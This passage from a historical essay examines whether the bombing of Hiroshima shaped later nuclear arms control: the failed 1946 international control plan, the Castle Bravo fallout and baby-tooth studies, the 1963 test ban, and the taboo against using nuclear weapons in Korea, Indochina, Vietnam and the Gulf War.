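American leaders were unwilling to give up their monopoly first. When Acheson's committee passed on the consultants' report, it stressed that nothing in the plan obliged the United States to stop making bombs at the outset or by any particular date. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) recounts that Truman refused to eliminate American weapons without a guarantee that the Soviet Union could not build its own. The American army was shrinking fast, and officials counted on the bomb to offset Soviet troops in Europe. But estimates of the American stockpile at the end of 1946 range from only about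 seven to eleven bombs, and Truman was visibly shocked in 1947 to learn how small it was.

Inspecting a closed society would have been a problem even with goodwill on both sides. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would have looked to Moscow like preparation for an attack, because a survey of mines and factories could also serve as a list of targets. This fear had some basis, since several American generals, including Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay, favoured using force to keep the Soviet Union from getting the bomb, and even the pacifist philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the United States to threaten war. D. V. Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, also expected that any international authority would in reality be American. The evidence for this obstacle is partly theoretical, because the talks never got as far as testing an inspection scheme.

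Espionage hurt the prospects for international control mainly through its effect on public opinion. In February 1946 the press reported that Soviet atomic spies were at work in North America. Public support fell, and even some scientists grew more cautious as rumours spread that Congress would investigate them. But historians disagree about how much the spying changed American policy towards the Soviet Union, and the United States proposed both of its plans after the scandal broke. Espionage probably also made a bargain less valuable to Stalin, because he was already stealing some of the information that the Americans were offering to share.

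Domestic politics made the American offer worse. Truman picked Baruch largely to please Congress and soon regretted it. The scientists spent much of 1946 lobbying for civilian control of the atomic industry at home, which left them less time to examine the international plan. Byrnes had angered powerful senators by leaving them out of his early diplomacy. Even with a better delegate and a united Congress, the United States would still have had to persuade Stalin.

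Some American support for international control was cynical. Byrnes set up Acheson's committee partly to keep atomic policy inside his own department. Baruch and his advisers preferred no agreement to a compromise because they expected the United States to stay ahead for decades. Others hoped mainly that the Soviet Union would be blamed if the talks failed. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that by mid-1946 the administration had lost whatever hope it had and was negotiating for propaganda.

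Sincere supporters also gave up. In 1947 Oppenheimer asked Baruch's successor to have the United States withdraw from the talks. The next year he wrote that Soviet non-cooperation was essential to explaining the failure, but that Americans also had to ask why they had not succeeded in something so important to them.

Zaidi and Dafoe think that better policymaking would probably not have saved the plan. Success might have required a change as drastic as Stalin's death in 1945, equal American and Soviet military strength, or leaders who were far more worried about an arms race. They acknowledge that historians know much less about the Soviet side than the American one.

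The last of those conditions is the most relevant to the claim about Hiroshima. Stalin does not appear to have feared either the bomb's effects or an arms race, and he thought he could catch up. Most American policymakers looked no more than about a decade ahead and expected to keep their lead. In 1946, neither government believed that both faced the same grave danger, so the process failed at the third step from catastrophe to treaty. We cannot tell from this case whether two frightened rivals would have agreed, but it is strong evidence against the idea that the destruction of two cities in a third country was enough to frighten them.

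### Whether the bombing made agreement harder

Hiroshima may have pushed the rivals apart, which would be more damaging to the strong form. Stalin's crash programme and stiffer diplomacy after August 1945 suggest that it did. Britain also restarted its own bomb project after the bombing, though it had no reason to fear an American attack. A country therefore did not have to be hostile to the United States to conclude that a great power needed the bomb.

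However, the American monopoly might have had the same effect even if no city had been destroyed. If the Soviet memoirs are right, Stalin already wanted to speed up the project when he was at Potsdam, before Hiroshima was bombed. His spies' reports of a successful test in the desert might have been enough. The timing suggests that the bombing at least hastened his decision, but nobody can say by how much.

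The bombing also helped bring about the American offer. Zaidi and Dafoe note that no other weapon of the 1940s inspired such radical proposals. They attribute the plan's appeal partly to public and official fear of atomic war, and also to the experience of the world war, the new international institutions and the scientists' prestige. The bombing therefore seems to have made Americans more willing to propose international control and Stalin less willing to accept it.

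Bohr had wanted to approach Moscow before any of this happened. It is hard to be confident that this would have worked. Stalin already had reports from his spies, so he would have learned little from an official disclosure except that the Americans were willing to discuss the project.

### What survived

The American government had published a detailed plan for giving up its most powerful weapon and sold it to the public for 20 cents a copy. Later efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons borrowed from the plan, particularly its principle of controlling materials more than knowledge.

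Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" proposal of December 1953 revived the idea of an international agency on much easier terms. The United States would share selected nuclear know-how with countries that promised not to build weapons, while disarmament became a distant goal. Soviet officials dismissed the proposal as propaganda, but the Soviet Union became a founding member of the resulting agency, the IAEA.

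The agency had far less power than the 1946 Authority would have had. The Authority would have owned the world's uranium and run the dangerous plants, whereas the agency mainly set rules and checked on plants that countries kept for themselves. By the 1950s prospectors had found that uranium was much more common than the consultants had believed, so owning all of it was no longer realistic. Governments therefore settled for something close to the inspection system that the consultants had judged inadequate by itself. Summerscales notes that India and Pakistan were among the countries that received peaceful nuclear assistance and later built weapons.

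## Fallout, the Cuban crisis and the test ban, 1954–1963

The United States and the Soviet Union reached their first significant arms control agreements in the summer of 1963. By then both governments worried about the hydrogen bomb, which could destroy a whole metropolitan area. Its fallout, the radioactive debris an explosion lifts into the air, could also fall on people far away, even in peacetime.

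### Castle Bravo and the Lucky Dragon

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. According to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014), the test's planners expected a yield of about 6 megatons (the force of 6 million tons of TNT), but it was 15 megatons, a thousand times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The bomb exploded on a coral reef, which greatly increased the fallout.

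A Japanese tuna boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, was 14 miles outside the area that the US Navy had declared dangerous. The Navy had drawn that boundary to keep foreign observers away, without regard to health. Later research put the crew's exposure at 290 roentgens, while the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran American bomb-making, allowed its staff 3.9. One of the 23 men, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September of a liver illness that radiation may have made worse. The fallout also sickened Marshall Islanders. Lewis Strauss, the Commission's chairman, claimed that the Americans had evacuated two contaminated atolls "immediately", but they had waited two days while the debris fell.

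The Eisenhower administration had wanted to keep even the word "thermonuclear" out of public discussion. The boat's return to port on 14 March made that impossible, and at the end of the month Strauss told reporters that a hydrogen bomb could destroy any city. A 1954 model, mentioned in another National Security Archive posting, mapped Bravo's fallout onto the northeastern United States. Americans could imagine fallout reaching their homes much more easily than they had imagined an atomic attack in 1945.

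The Japanese reaction was the strongest. Fear of "A-bombed tuna" drove away the customers of fishmongers and sushi dealers, 500 of whom met at Tokyo's Tsukiji market and began collecting signatures for a ban and for compensation. A month later, housewives organised in Suginami, a ward of Tokyo. Legend credits them with spontaneously starting the national petition against the bomb, an account Nishimoto (1995) corrects in *The Early Days of the Campaign Against Atomic and Hydrogen Bombs*. The Suginami group gathered 265,000 names in a month, equal to 68 percent of the ward's population. In little more than a year the national total reached 32.59 million, about a third of all Japanese.

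The signatories wanted a ban on all military uses of nuclear energy, although a ban on hydrogen bomb tests would have been enough to stop further contamination of tuna. In *The opening of the nationwide movement against atomic and hydrogen bombs*, Ubuki argues that this wider demand came from the memory of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

But the petition also drew public attention to the damage in Hiroshima and Nagasaki, a subject that had been taboo under the occupation, according to Nishimoto. The early campaigners had almost forgotten the survivors. Heiichi Fujii, who ran a lumber company in Hiroshima, had to lobby to hold a world conference in the city and to include survivors on its agenda, and one member of the local committee objected that they would stir up a fuss. The conference opened on 6 August 1955. It and related events drew about 5,000 people, including Americans and Soviet doctors,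 according to Chugoku Shimbun.

Not all survivors opposed nuclear weapons. Naono (2023), in *From Experience to Anti-Nuclear Convictions*, cites polls from the 1950s in which nearly 20 percent of survivors thought nuclear bombs necessary and 7 percent wanted Japan's own forces to have them. In the first years after the war, people even in the bombed cities had tended to credit the bombs with bringing peace. Naono concludes that the survivors' anti-nuclear convictions came largely from the movement that followed Bravo. This counts against the strong claim that the lesson of Hiroshima was already fixed in 1945 and then influenced later events. People in Japan worked out much of that lesson after 1954, in response to the Bravo test.

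### Fear in Moscow and Washington

News of Bravo also reached the Soviet physicists who were building hydrogen bombs. Yuri Smirnov and Vladislav Zubok, in the Cold War International History Project's *Soviet Nuclear History* (1994), describe a draft article that Kurchatov and three senior colleagues finished at the end of March 1954. The article was mainly about the danger of war, though its ostensible purpose was to rebut "Atoms for Peace". The physicists wrote that one bomb could flatten every home within 10 to 15 kilometres, that defence was practically impossible, and that exploding about a hundred hydrogen bombs could end all life on earth. They also mentioned the *Lucky Dragon*.

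The figure of a hundred was almost certainly far too pessimistic. Over the next decade the nuclear powers exploded several hundred megatons in the atmosphere, which did real harm but far less than the figure implied. Still, the Soviet Union's most trusted weapons scientists believed it and told their leaders, which is what matters for the politics of 1954. Their minister sent the draft to Nikita Khrushchev, the head of the Communist Party, on 1 April, with copies to Premier Georgy Malenkov and to Molotov. He suggested publishing it under the names of well-known scientists from outside the weapons programme, but someone in the leadership, presumably Khrushchev or Molotov, stopped it.

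Malenkov had already said much the same in public. On 12 March, the day after news broke that Bravo had forced evacuations, he said in an election speech that a new world war with modern weapons would mean "the end of world civilization". Smirnov and Zubok suspect that the physicists had briefed him by then, but they cannot prove it. TIME's *The Cold War* observed that his claim was new to Russians, whose leaders had always told them that another war would destroy only capitalism.

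Malenkov's remark also contradicted party doctrine, because socialism could not win a war that killed everyone. After Khrushchev and Molotov criticized him at a party meeting in April, he retreated and said that an atomic attack by the West would lead to the "collapse of the capitalist social system." His rivals raised the remark again when they demoted him early in 1955. Molotov asked why anyone should build socialism if everyone was going to die, and suggested handing out coffins instead. A party document from that February, in the Wilson Center's digital archive, condemns Malenkov's remark as "theoretically mistaken and politically harmful".

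Khrushchev used the same phrase against Malenkov, then adopted Malenkov's view, and in 1956 had the party drop its doctrine that another world war was inevitable. It is unclear whether he ever believed his criticism or simply found it useful in a struggle for power. Anyone in Washington who judged Soviet fears from Soviet speeches in 1955 would have been badly misled.

Western leaders were frightened too. Holloway's *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* quotes a letter that Churchill, again prime minister, wrote to Eisenhower on 9 March 1954. Churchill had read about the first American hydrogen explosion, which had taken place in 1952, and had heard that four or five of the latest bombs would obliterate several million Londoners. At a summit in Geneva in July 1955, Eisenhower tried to make sure the Soviet leaders understood the danger. He told them over dinner that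 a country using such weapons "genuinely risked destroying itself" and that the winds would carry the fallout across the Northern Hemisphere.

Eisenhower also spoke privately with Marshal Zhukov, the Soviet defence minister, whom he had known as a fellow commander in the Second World War. According to the Soviet record, Eisenhower said that even scientists did not know what would happen if 200 hydrogen bombs exploded in a month. Zhukov agreed, and said he personally favoured abolishing the weapons. The previous September, Zhukov had supervised an exercise in the Urals in which an aircraft dropped an atomic bomb and 44,000 soldiers then fought a mock battle at the site.

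Khrushchev recalled coming home from Geneva encouraged, because he had realised that his enemies probably feared him as much as he feared them. Holloway argues that by the mid-1950s the unacceptability of nuclear war had become "common knowledge" among the leaders, in the technical sense that each leader knew it, knew that the others knew it, knew that they knew he knew it, and so on. This is a very full form of shared threat perception, and it arose without an agreement or a new attack on a city. The leaders talked about megatons, winds and fallout, and none of their remarks quoted here mentions Hiroshima.

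Yet a treaty took eight more years. One reason is that a leader can exploit a rival's fear, so the common knowledge that nuclear war would be a catastrophe made bluffing more attractive, even though it also made a deliberate war less likely. During the Suez crisis of 1956, Khrushchev threatened Britain and France with missiles, and he wrongly concluded that this had made them withdraw from Egypt. From 1958 he pressed the West to give up its rights in Berlin. "The people with the strongest nerves will be the winners," he said that year. He knew that nuclear war would be a catastrophe and that Eisenhower agreed, so he expected Eisenhower to back down if pushed hard enough.

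### Strontium-90 and the baby teeth

The public worried less about 200 hydrogen bombs exploding in a month than about the tests already under way. The fallout that frightened people most contained strontium-90, a radioactive substance that did not exist before the bomb. It came down with the rain, passed from grass through cows into milk, and settled in children's bones because the body treats it like calcium, which it resembles chemically. There it could cause cancer, and half of it takes about 29 years to decay.

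In 1958 US health officials reported that milk from St Louis had the most strontium-90 of the five cities they had tested. They said that drinking such milk for a lifetime would give a person only about a quarter of the safe dose. The Appendix's *Atomic Anxiety and the Tooth Fairy* (2014) explains that many physicists doubted any dose was safe. The chemist Linus Pauling had by then presented the United Nations with a petition against testing signed by 9,235 scientists.

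Nobody knew how much strontium-90 people were absorbing, since the only bones available came from autopsies. In August 1958 the biochemist Herman Kalckar proposed using baby teeth. A front tooth takes up strontium while it forms, around the time of birth, and keeps most of it until the child sheds the tooth at about seven. Teeth shed in 1958 would show the levels of about 1951, before the first hydrogen bomb, and give scientists a baseline if they collected them soon.

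A committee of St Louis scientists and volunteers began collecting baby teeth that December. They recruited schools, dentists and libraries, and sent each child a badge that read "I gave my tooth to science." Dentists examined the teeth, staff pooled them by year of birth, and a laboratory measured the strontium. The first results, which the physician Louise Reiss published in November 1961, showed far more strontium-90 in children born in 1954 than in those born in 1951. Breastfed children had about as much as those raised on cow's milk.

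The survey had collected about 320,000 teeth when it ended in 1970. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *St. Louis Baby Tooth Study* cites a 1966 paper that found more than 30 times as much strontium-90 in children born in 1958 as in those born in 1947. *Incisors in the heartland* (Mangano, 2011) reports a fiftyfold rise between children born in 1950 and those born in 1963.

The survey probably mattered more for the ratification of the test ban than for President Kennedy's decision to sign it, though its admirers often say it persuaded him. History News Network points out that he was already seeking a ban. The committee did send its results to his science adviser, and Reiss's son remembered the president telephoning her at home. But Kennedy could only have known of the smaller, earlier findings, not the fiftyfold rise, because children born in 1963 still had their baby teeth when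 he died. Reiss's husband Eric, also a physician, presented the survey's results to the Senate in support of the treaty. CounterPunch's *Nuclear Fallout and Baby Teeth* (2022) quotes Kennedy's warning to the public about "children and grandchildren with cancer in their bones".

The Soviet government heard a similar warning from one of its own bomb designers. At Kurchatov's suggestion, Andrei Sakharov studied the long-term effects of fallout and estimated that each megaton exploded in the air might claim 10,000 victims over several thousand years. Khrushchev personally approved the publication of Sakharov's articles in 1958, including a popular version that Soviet magazines translated for readers abroad. Khrushchev may have been sincere, but the articles were also useful propaganda against American testing.

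### The moratorium and the inspection dispute

Indian Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru called for a halt to testing soon after Bravo. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff rejected the idea in a secret memorandum of April 1954. They believed the United States was ahead in weapons technology and that Moscow could use a pause to catch up, then break the agreement. They accepted that a moratorium might bring political benefits, but expected these to be short-lived.

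Khrushchev announced a unilateral halt to Soviet testing on 31 March 1958, just after the Soviet Union had completed a series of tests. The United States and Britain stopped testing that autumn, when talks on a permanent ban opened in Geneva. The talks stalled over inspection, as earlier negotiations had in 1946. A country could detect an atmospheric explosion from far beyond the tester's borders because the debris drifted. But a small underground explosion shook the ground much as an earthquake did, and seismologists could not always tell the two apart. The Americans wanted the right to send inspectors to suspicious sites, but the Soviet government suspected that the inspectors would be spies.

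Scientists from both blocs, who had begun meeting privately, looked for technical ways to narrow the disagreement. By early 1963 the Soviet Union was offering two or three inspections a year and the United States was asking for seven. This small gap reflected larger concerns. American senators feared that Moscow would cheat between visits, and Khrushchev thought that allowing any visits was already a humiliating concession.

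The moratorium had collapsed by then. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, during a new crisis over Berlin, and the Americans soon followed. On 30 October a Soviet aircraft dropped a 50-megaton bomb over the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya. The explosion was the largest ever made, but it produced much less fallout than Bravo because the fireball never touched the ground. In the same Cold War International History Project bulletin, Viktor Adamsky and Yuri Smirnov reject the later claim by some Russians that this test frightened the West into signing the treaty, since the negotiations lasted nearly two more years. They allow that the explosion may have helped indirectly.

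Both governments thus knew a good deal about fallout when they began some of the heaviest testing of the Cold War. Fear of fallout had been enough to make them pause testing, but a dispute over Berlin ended the pause.

### What Cuba taught the two leaders

In May 1962 Khrushchev decided to send nuclear missiles to Cuba in secret, partly to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American invasion and partly to offset the American lead in nuclear weapons. The United States had over 27,000, while the Soviet Union had roughly 3,300. American officials discovered the missile sites on 15 October. A week later Kennedy announced a naval blockade, which he called a "quarantine", and demanded that Khrushchev remove the missiles.

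Neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev wanted a war, but in Holloway's account one might have started anyway, through a miscalculation or a subordinate acting without orders. Khrushchev told his colleagues that if the Americans attacked Cuba, the Soviet forces there would respond and a "big war" could follow. On 26 October he wrote to Kennedy that the two of them were pulling on a rope with the "knot of war" tied in it, and that the harder they pulled, the tighter it would become, until even the man who had tied it could not undo it. The same day Castro urged Khrushchev to be ready to strike the United States first with nuclear weapons if it invaded Cuba. Khrushchev was appalled, and wrote back to explain what a thermonuclear war would be like.

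The crisis ended on 28 October, when Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles. In return, Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

Jensen (2021) describes four Soviet submarines that carried nuclear torpedoes during the Cuban crisis without clear instructions about what to do in a confrontation. The US Navy forced them to surface, and none fired. The Americans learned of the torpedoes only decades later, so this cannot have shaped the lessons Kennedy drew from the crisis in 1962. He had other reasons for alarm, including the shooting down of an American spy plane over Cuba while he was trying to negotiate. Robert McNamara, his defence secretary, had believed that the two sides might be able to fight within agreed limits, but concluded after Cuba that nobody could control what would happen.

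When Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in October 1964, they drew up an indictment in which they wrote that the Cuban crisis "gave a terrible fright to the man who organized this dangerous undertaking." This is the best evidence of his fear, because they had no wish to flatter him. The leaders had known since Geneva that a nuclear war would be a disaster. They learned from the Cuban crisis that one might still happen, even though each side knew this and knew that the other did too.

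The crisis also intensified the arms race. A Pentagon history, summarised in the Cold War International History Project bulletin, argues that the forced retreat was a "catalyst" for a large Soviet programme of intercontinental missiles. The historians had no access to Soviet military archives, so they inferred this link, but the build-up that followed is not in doubt. The fear that made Khrushchev want a safer relationship also helped persuade the Soviet leadership that it needed more weapons.

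### The hotline and the treaty

The two governments agreed on a direct communications link on 20 June 1963. During the crisis, urgent messages between the leaders had taken hours to arrive. The "hotline" was a pair of teleprinters rather than a telephone, and written messages gave each side time to translate and think. The agreement did not limit any weapon, and neither leader had to use the link or tell the truth over it.

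The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 5 August. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water (Munz 2021, *Harvard University research revives use of decades-old famous St. Louis Baby Tooth*). It allowed underground tests as long as their debris stayed within the testing country's borders. Each side could detect the banned tests from outside the other's territory, so the negotiators could drop the inspections they had argued over for five years. France and China refused to sign.

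The treaty worked as a health measure. Studies of baby teeth in several European countries found sharp falls in strontium-90 after it took effect, according to Mangano. But it did very little to restrain weapons. The Americans and the Soviets moved their testing underground, and each carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. The United States stopped testing only in 1992. Alvarez and Mangano (2022) conclude that the treaty did not slow the arms build-up, and describe it instead as the first global environmental agreement.

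### Why they signed, and whether Hiroshima mattered

Worry about fallout made a partial ban worth having, but the problem of verification determined which tests it covered. The treaty banned the tests that spread fallout and allowed underground tests, which did not. But each side could also detect the banned tests from a distance, whereas underground tests might need inspectors, so the terms alone do not show that fallout was the motive. Kennedy had wanted to ban underground tests as well and settled for less when he could not get agreement on inspections.

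Outside Japan, Hiroshima contributed little to this worry about fallout. American officials had denied in 1945 that the ruins were dangerously radioactive, and most Americans learned about fallout when it was found in milk and rain. The connection was strong in Japan, where the *Lucky Dragon*'s crew were reluctant to let American doctors examine them for fear of becoming "experimental material".

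Fear of accidental war explains the hotline almost completely. It explains the test ban treaty less directly, since nuclear testing had not caused the Cuban crisis, but it explains the timing well. Talks that had gone on for years succeeded within ten months of the crisis, although the science of fallout had changed little in that time. If the leaders were thinking of the Second World War at all, they had more reason to remember the surprise attacks of 1941 than the atomic bombings of 1945. Holloway notes that memories of the German invasion of the Soviet Union and of Pearl Harbor made both sides more afraid of another such attack.

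Kennedy also wanted to hinder China's bomb, a motive that had nothing to do with Hiroshima. In July 1963 he told Averell Harriman, his negotiator in Moscow, to sound out Khrushchev about stopping it, but Khrushchev would not take up the subject. The motive is well established on the American side but harder to show on the Soviet side, although Khrushchev had quarrelled openly with Mao and had his own reasons to isolate him. The treaty failed to stop China, which did not sign it and exploded its first bomb in the atmosphere in October 1964.

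In *The Power of Protest*, the historian Lawrence Wittner describes how the Japanese petition grew into an international movement and argues that such movements pushed reluctant governments into restraint. The Joint Chiefs' memorandum partly supports him, since even the military admitted that a moratorium would be popular. But the movement was already strong in 1958 and got only a pause in testing, which ended when relations over Berlin worsened. Protest seems to have kept a test ban on the agenda until the Cuban crisis gave both leaders a stronger reason to agree to one.

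It is also the explanation in which Hiroshima matters most. Norman Cousins, an American magazine editor, wrote a famous essay against the bomb within days of the attack. In 1955 he brought 25 young women disfigured at Hiroshima to New York for surgery, and two years later he helped found the main American group opposed to testing. In the winter and spring of 1962–63 he carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev that helped restart the stalled talks. Through Cousins, Hiroshima had a fairly direct influence on the treaty. It had no comparable influence on the Soviet side, where the people who warned Khrushchev were the physicists who had built his hydrogen bombs, and they argued from their own calculations and from Bravo.

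## Why nuclear weapons have not been used again

In 1960 the novelist C. P. Snow wrote that thermonuclear war within the decade was a "mathematical certainty" unless the nuclear powers drastically cut their arsenals. Schelling, an economist who had worked on nuclear strategy since the 1950s, recalled in *An Astonishing Sixty Years* (2005) that nobody seemed to find this extravagant. He called the absence of nuclear war the most spectacular event of the past half century. Many people credit Hiroshima and Nagasaki with this restraint, and the case that the bombings contributed to it is stronger than the case that they contributed to any treaty.

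Fear of retaliation is enough to explain why the United States and the Soviet Union did not attack each other once both had large arsenals, but not why American presidents did not use nuclear weapons in wars against enemies that had none. Those wars are therefore a better test of whether something else restrained them. *The Nuclear Taboo* (Tannenwald, 1999) compares three of them with 1945, when American officials assumed they would use the bomb on Japan as soon as it was ready.

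### Korea, 1950–1953

North Korea invaded the South in June 1950 and nearly drove the American and South Korean armies off the peninsula. Chinese troops entered the war that autumn, and the two armies again risked defeat. The Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb but could do little to threaten the United States.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff had military reasons for not using the bomb in Korea. The United States had few bombs and might need them in Europe, Korea offered few good targets, and a bomb that failed to decide a battle would no longer deter anyone. Other officers disagreed about the targets. Tannenwald noticed that those who wanted to use the bomb tended to find suitable targets and those who opposed it tended not to, so it is hard to treat the lack of targets as a cause separate from their views on using the bomb.

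Diplomats worried about opinion abroad. In November 1950 a State Department official warned that the bomb was seen as "a peculiar monster conceived by American cunning". Later that month Truman gave reporters the impression that he was considering using it, and the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington in alarm. An American at the United Nations reported complaints that his country would use mass destruction "on Asians but not on Europeans." Canada's Department of External Affairs made a similar point about public anxiety in *Korea and the Atomic Bomb* (1950), and warned that using the bomb would endanger alliances and waste it on a secondary theatre.

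Truman later recalled that he could not bring himself to order the slaughter of 25 million people. Dean Rusk, then an assistant secretary of state, said that destroying Chinese cities would have left Americans wearing "the mark of Cain for generations to come." Both men were speaking in hindsight, and documents from the time contain more about allies and world opinion than about conscience. The refusal was also not absolute, since in April 1951 the American commander, General Matthew Ridgway, received authority to make an atomic strike if China launched a major air attack from outside Korea.

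Eisenhower was much more willing to use the bomb. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 131st Meeting of the National Security Council* (1953) records him suggesting the use of tactical (battlefield) atomic weapons against Chinese and North Korean troops massed around Kaesong. He said that if the allies objected, they might be asked for three or more extra divisions instead. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, complained that the Soviets had succeeded in setting atomic weapons apart from all others. Dulles wanted to "break down this false distinction."

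At another meeting in March, Eisenhower agreed that the "tabu" on atomic weapons would have to be destroyed, but Dulles conceded that world opinion ruled them out for the present. In May the Council approved a plan for a major attack on China if the peace talks collapsed. One general outlined how American forces would drive Chinese soldiers out of their trenches with mustard gas and then hit them with atomic weapons. China accepted terms a few weeks later, before Eisenhower had to make the final choice. Tannenwald allows that this was partly luck, although the taboo had delayed a decision.

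### Indochina, 1954

The best-known remark linking a president's restraint to Hiroshima is probably unreliable. In the spring of 1954, Vietnamese communist forces surrounded a French garrison at Dien Bien Phu, and some of Eisenhower's advisers considered saving it with atomic bombs. Eisenhower supposedly replied, "You boys must be crazy," and said "we can't use those awful things against Asians" twice in ten years. The National Park Service's *The Problem of Massive Retaliation* repeats the story as fact. But History News Network's *Ambrose on Eisenhower* points out that the only source is Stephen Ambrose's 1984 biography, and the interview he based it on may never have taken place.

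Eisenhower's national security adviser, Robert Cutler, left a better record of a conversation with Eisenhower and Vice President Nixon on 30 April. Cutler (1954) wrote in *Memorandum by the Special Assistant to the President for National Security Affairs* that they thought a "new weapon" was very unlikely to be effective in the jungle around Dien Bien Phu, and that ordinary bombs and napalm would do better. They also thought the United States might offer the French "a few" if the French wanted them. In Nixon's memoirs, Eisenhower instead said that the United States could not use the bomb unilaterally. Neither account mentions Hiroshima or any moral objection.

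Eisenhower worried about how allies would react. A State Department record of another discussion about defending Southeast Asia shows that he hoped some other country would raise the subject of atomic weapons first. Ridgway, by now the army's chief of staff, shelved its studies of a nuclear strike, according to the Vietnam War Commemoration's *Viet Minh Attack Dien Bien Phu*. He later wrote that using nuclear weapons for anything short of retaliation or national survival would be "the ultimate in immorality". The garrison fell on 7 May.

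Eisenhower continued the campaign in public in March 1955, during a crisis over islands held by Taiwan, when he said he saw no reason not to use nuclear weapons on strictly military targets "just exactly as you would use a bullet". Schelling thinks Eisenhower was trying to persuade people rather than stating policy. The campaign had plainly failed by the end of the decade. In 1958 Eisenhower told Dulles that perhaps two-thirds of the world and half of Americans opposed their policy of relying on nuclear weapons.

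### Vietnam

The United States lost the Vietnam War without using nuclear weapons. Tannenwald (2003), in *Nuclear Weapons and the Vietnam War*, calls the war one of the strongest tests of the nuclear taboo, because the United States had plenty of warheads, there were plausible targets such as ports, bridges and airfields, and officials had little fear of nuclear retaliation. They did fear a wider war with China, although they disagreed bitterly about how likely that was.

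President Johnson gave the clearest public statement of the restraint on using nuclear weapons in September 1964, while campaigning against Barry Goldwater, who wanted to treat small nuclear weapons more like conventional ones. "For 19 peril-filled years no nation has loosed the atom against another," Johnson said. He was counting from Nagasaki, but he emphasized the years without nuclear attacks more than the bombing itself.

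His officials thought about 1945 more directly when they considered how Asians would react. A month after the speech, George Ball, the under secretary of state, predicted that even one bomb would cause profound shock in Japan and "among the nonwhite nations on every continent," and that the Soviet Union would point out that only the United States had ever used nuclear weapons in war. Rusk, now secretary of state, had found on a trip to Asia that even Chiang Kai-shek, the fiercely anti-communist leader of Taiwan, opposed using them there. Rusk recalled that many Asians saw an element of racial discrimination in their use. American officials knew that a second use in Asia would look like a pattern, and this concern is the most traceable influence of Hiroshima on any of the later decisions.

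But others drew the opposite lesson from 1945 and saw Hiroshima as a successful precedent. The South Vietnamese leader Nguyen Khanh told the Americans that he had no objection to the bomb, since it had saved Japanese as well as American lives. General William Westmoreland, the American commander in Vietnam, thought a few small nuclear weapons might have ended the war quickly, and compared them to the bombs that had sent a message to Japan.

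In 1966 four scientists who advised the Pentagon heard that an official had suggested it might be good to "toss in a nuke from time to time". They were appalled and wrote a secret study of what would happen. They calculated that closing supply routes such as the Ho Chi Minh Trail would take 3,000 tactical weapons a year. If the other side obtained such weapons, American bases would also be much easier targets than guerrillas in a forest. The study made a military case against using the bomb, but one of the four, the physicist Steven Weinberg, later explained that his own objections were ethical and political. He had expected a hard-headed military argument to be more persuasive to the Pentagon. Historians who count the reasons given in official papers may therefore underestimate moral motives.

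Under Johnson, the most serious discussion of using nuclear weapons came in early 1968, when up to 20,000 North Vietnamese soldiers surrounded 6,000 US Marines at Khe Sanh. Westmoreland set up a secret group to study nuclear options. Officials in Washington shut it down because they feared a leak, but rumours still caused an outcry.

Robert McNamara, Johnson's defence secretary until 1968, insisted in 1997 that he and his colleagues had rejected nuclear weapons because "we thought it was wrong," not because of what the world might think. Tannenwald finds it implausible that world opinion played no part. In April 1965 McNamara had told reporters, on condition that they not name him, that inhibitions about using nuclear weapons were not overwhelming, though this was probably a bluff aimed at Hanoi and Moscow.

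Nixon seems to have had no such scruples. He wrote that he had considered nuclear weapons before taking office and rejected them because of the "domestic and international uproar" that would follow. In 1969 his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, and a few associates drew up a plan for a massive attack on North Vietnam, possibly including nuclear strikes on mountain passes. Nixon cancelled it after huge anti-war protests that October. Kissinger later denied that the government had ever considered using nuclear weapons on any specific occasion. Tannenwald thinks he overstated this, but the memoirs from these years are so selective that it is hard to know how close the nuclear part of the plan came to approval.

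### The Gulf War, 1991

By the Gulf War of 1990–91, American officials hardly discussed using nuclear weapons. When Defense Secretary Dick Cheney asked about nuclear options in October 1990, General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, answered, "Let's not even think about nukes." John Sununu, the White House chief of staff, reportedly said, "We just don't do things like that." That December, President George H. W. Bush privately decided not to retaliate with nuclear weapons even if Iraq used chemical ones. Schelling, who thought battlefield nuclear weapons would have been the military's natural choice in that situation, underestimated how firm the restraint had become.

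The war is still a fairly weak test, because the coalition was confident of winning without nuclear weapons. Tannenwald replies that the United States had good conventional alternatives partly because decades of stigma had led it to develop them. That is plausible, but a military that simply wanted more flexible weapons would have developed them too.

### Four explanations

Tannenwald defines the taboo as a belief that using nuclear weapons first is wrong, as distinct from the fact that nobody has used them again. A leader may share the belief, as McNamara apparently did, or may only fear other people who share it, as Nixon did. The political scientist T. V. Paul prefers the term "tradition" and attributes it to concern for reputation, since a country that used the bomb, above all against an enemy without one, would damage its standing. Schelling stresses convention. People treat nuclear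 weapons as different because everyone else does, and every year of non-use makes the line between nuclear and ordinary weapons clearer and harder to cross. Others think that fear of retaliation and a lack of good targets are enough to explain non-use.

These explanations overlap, but they disagree about some cases.

| Explanation | What it predicts that the others do not | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
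| Moral taboo (Tannenwald) | Leaders refuse even if nobody would find out, and dislike even studying the option | McNamara and Powell |
| Reputation (Paul) | Leaders without scruples hold back when others are watching, but might not if they could act in secret | Nixon in 1969 |
| Convention (Schelling) | The size and effects of the weapon do not matter, and the length of the record does | Johnson's 1964 speech |
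| Deterrence and lack of targets | Leaders use the bomb once it is militarily useful and the enemy cannot reply | The Joint Chiefs in 1950 |

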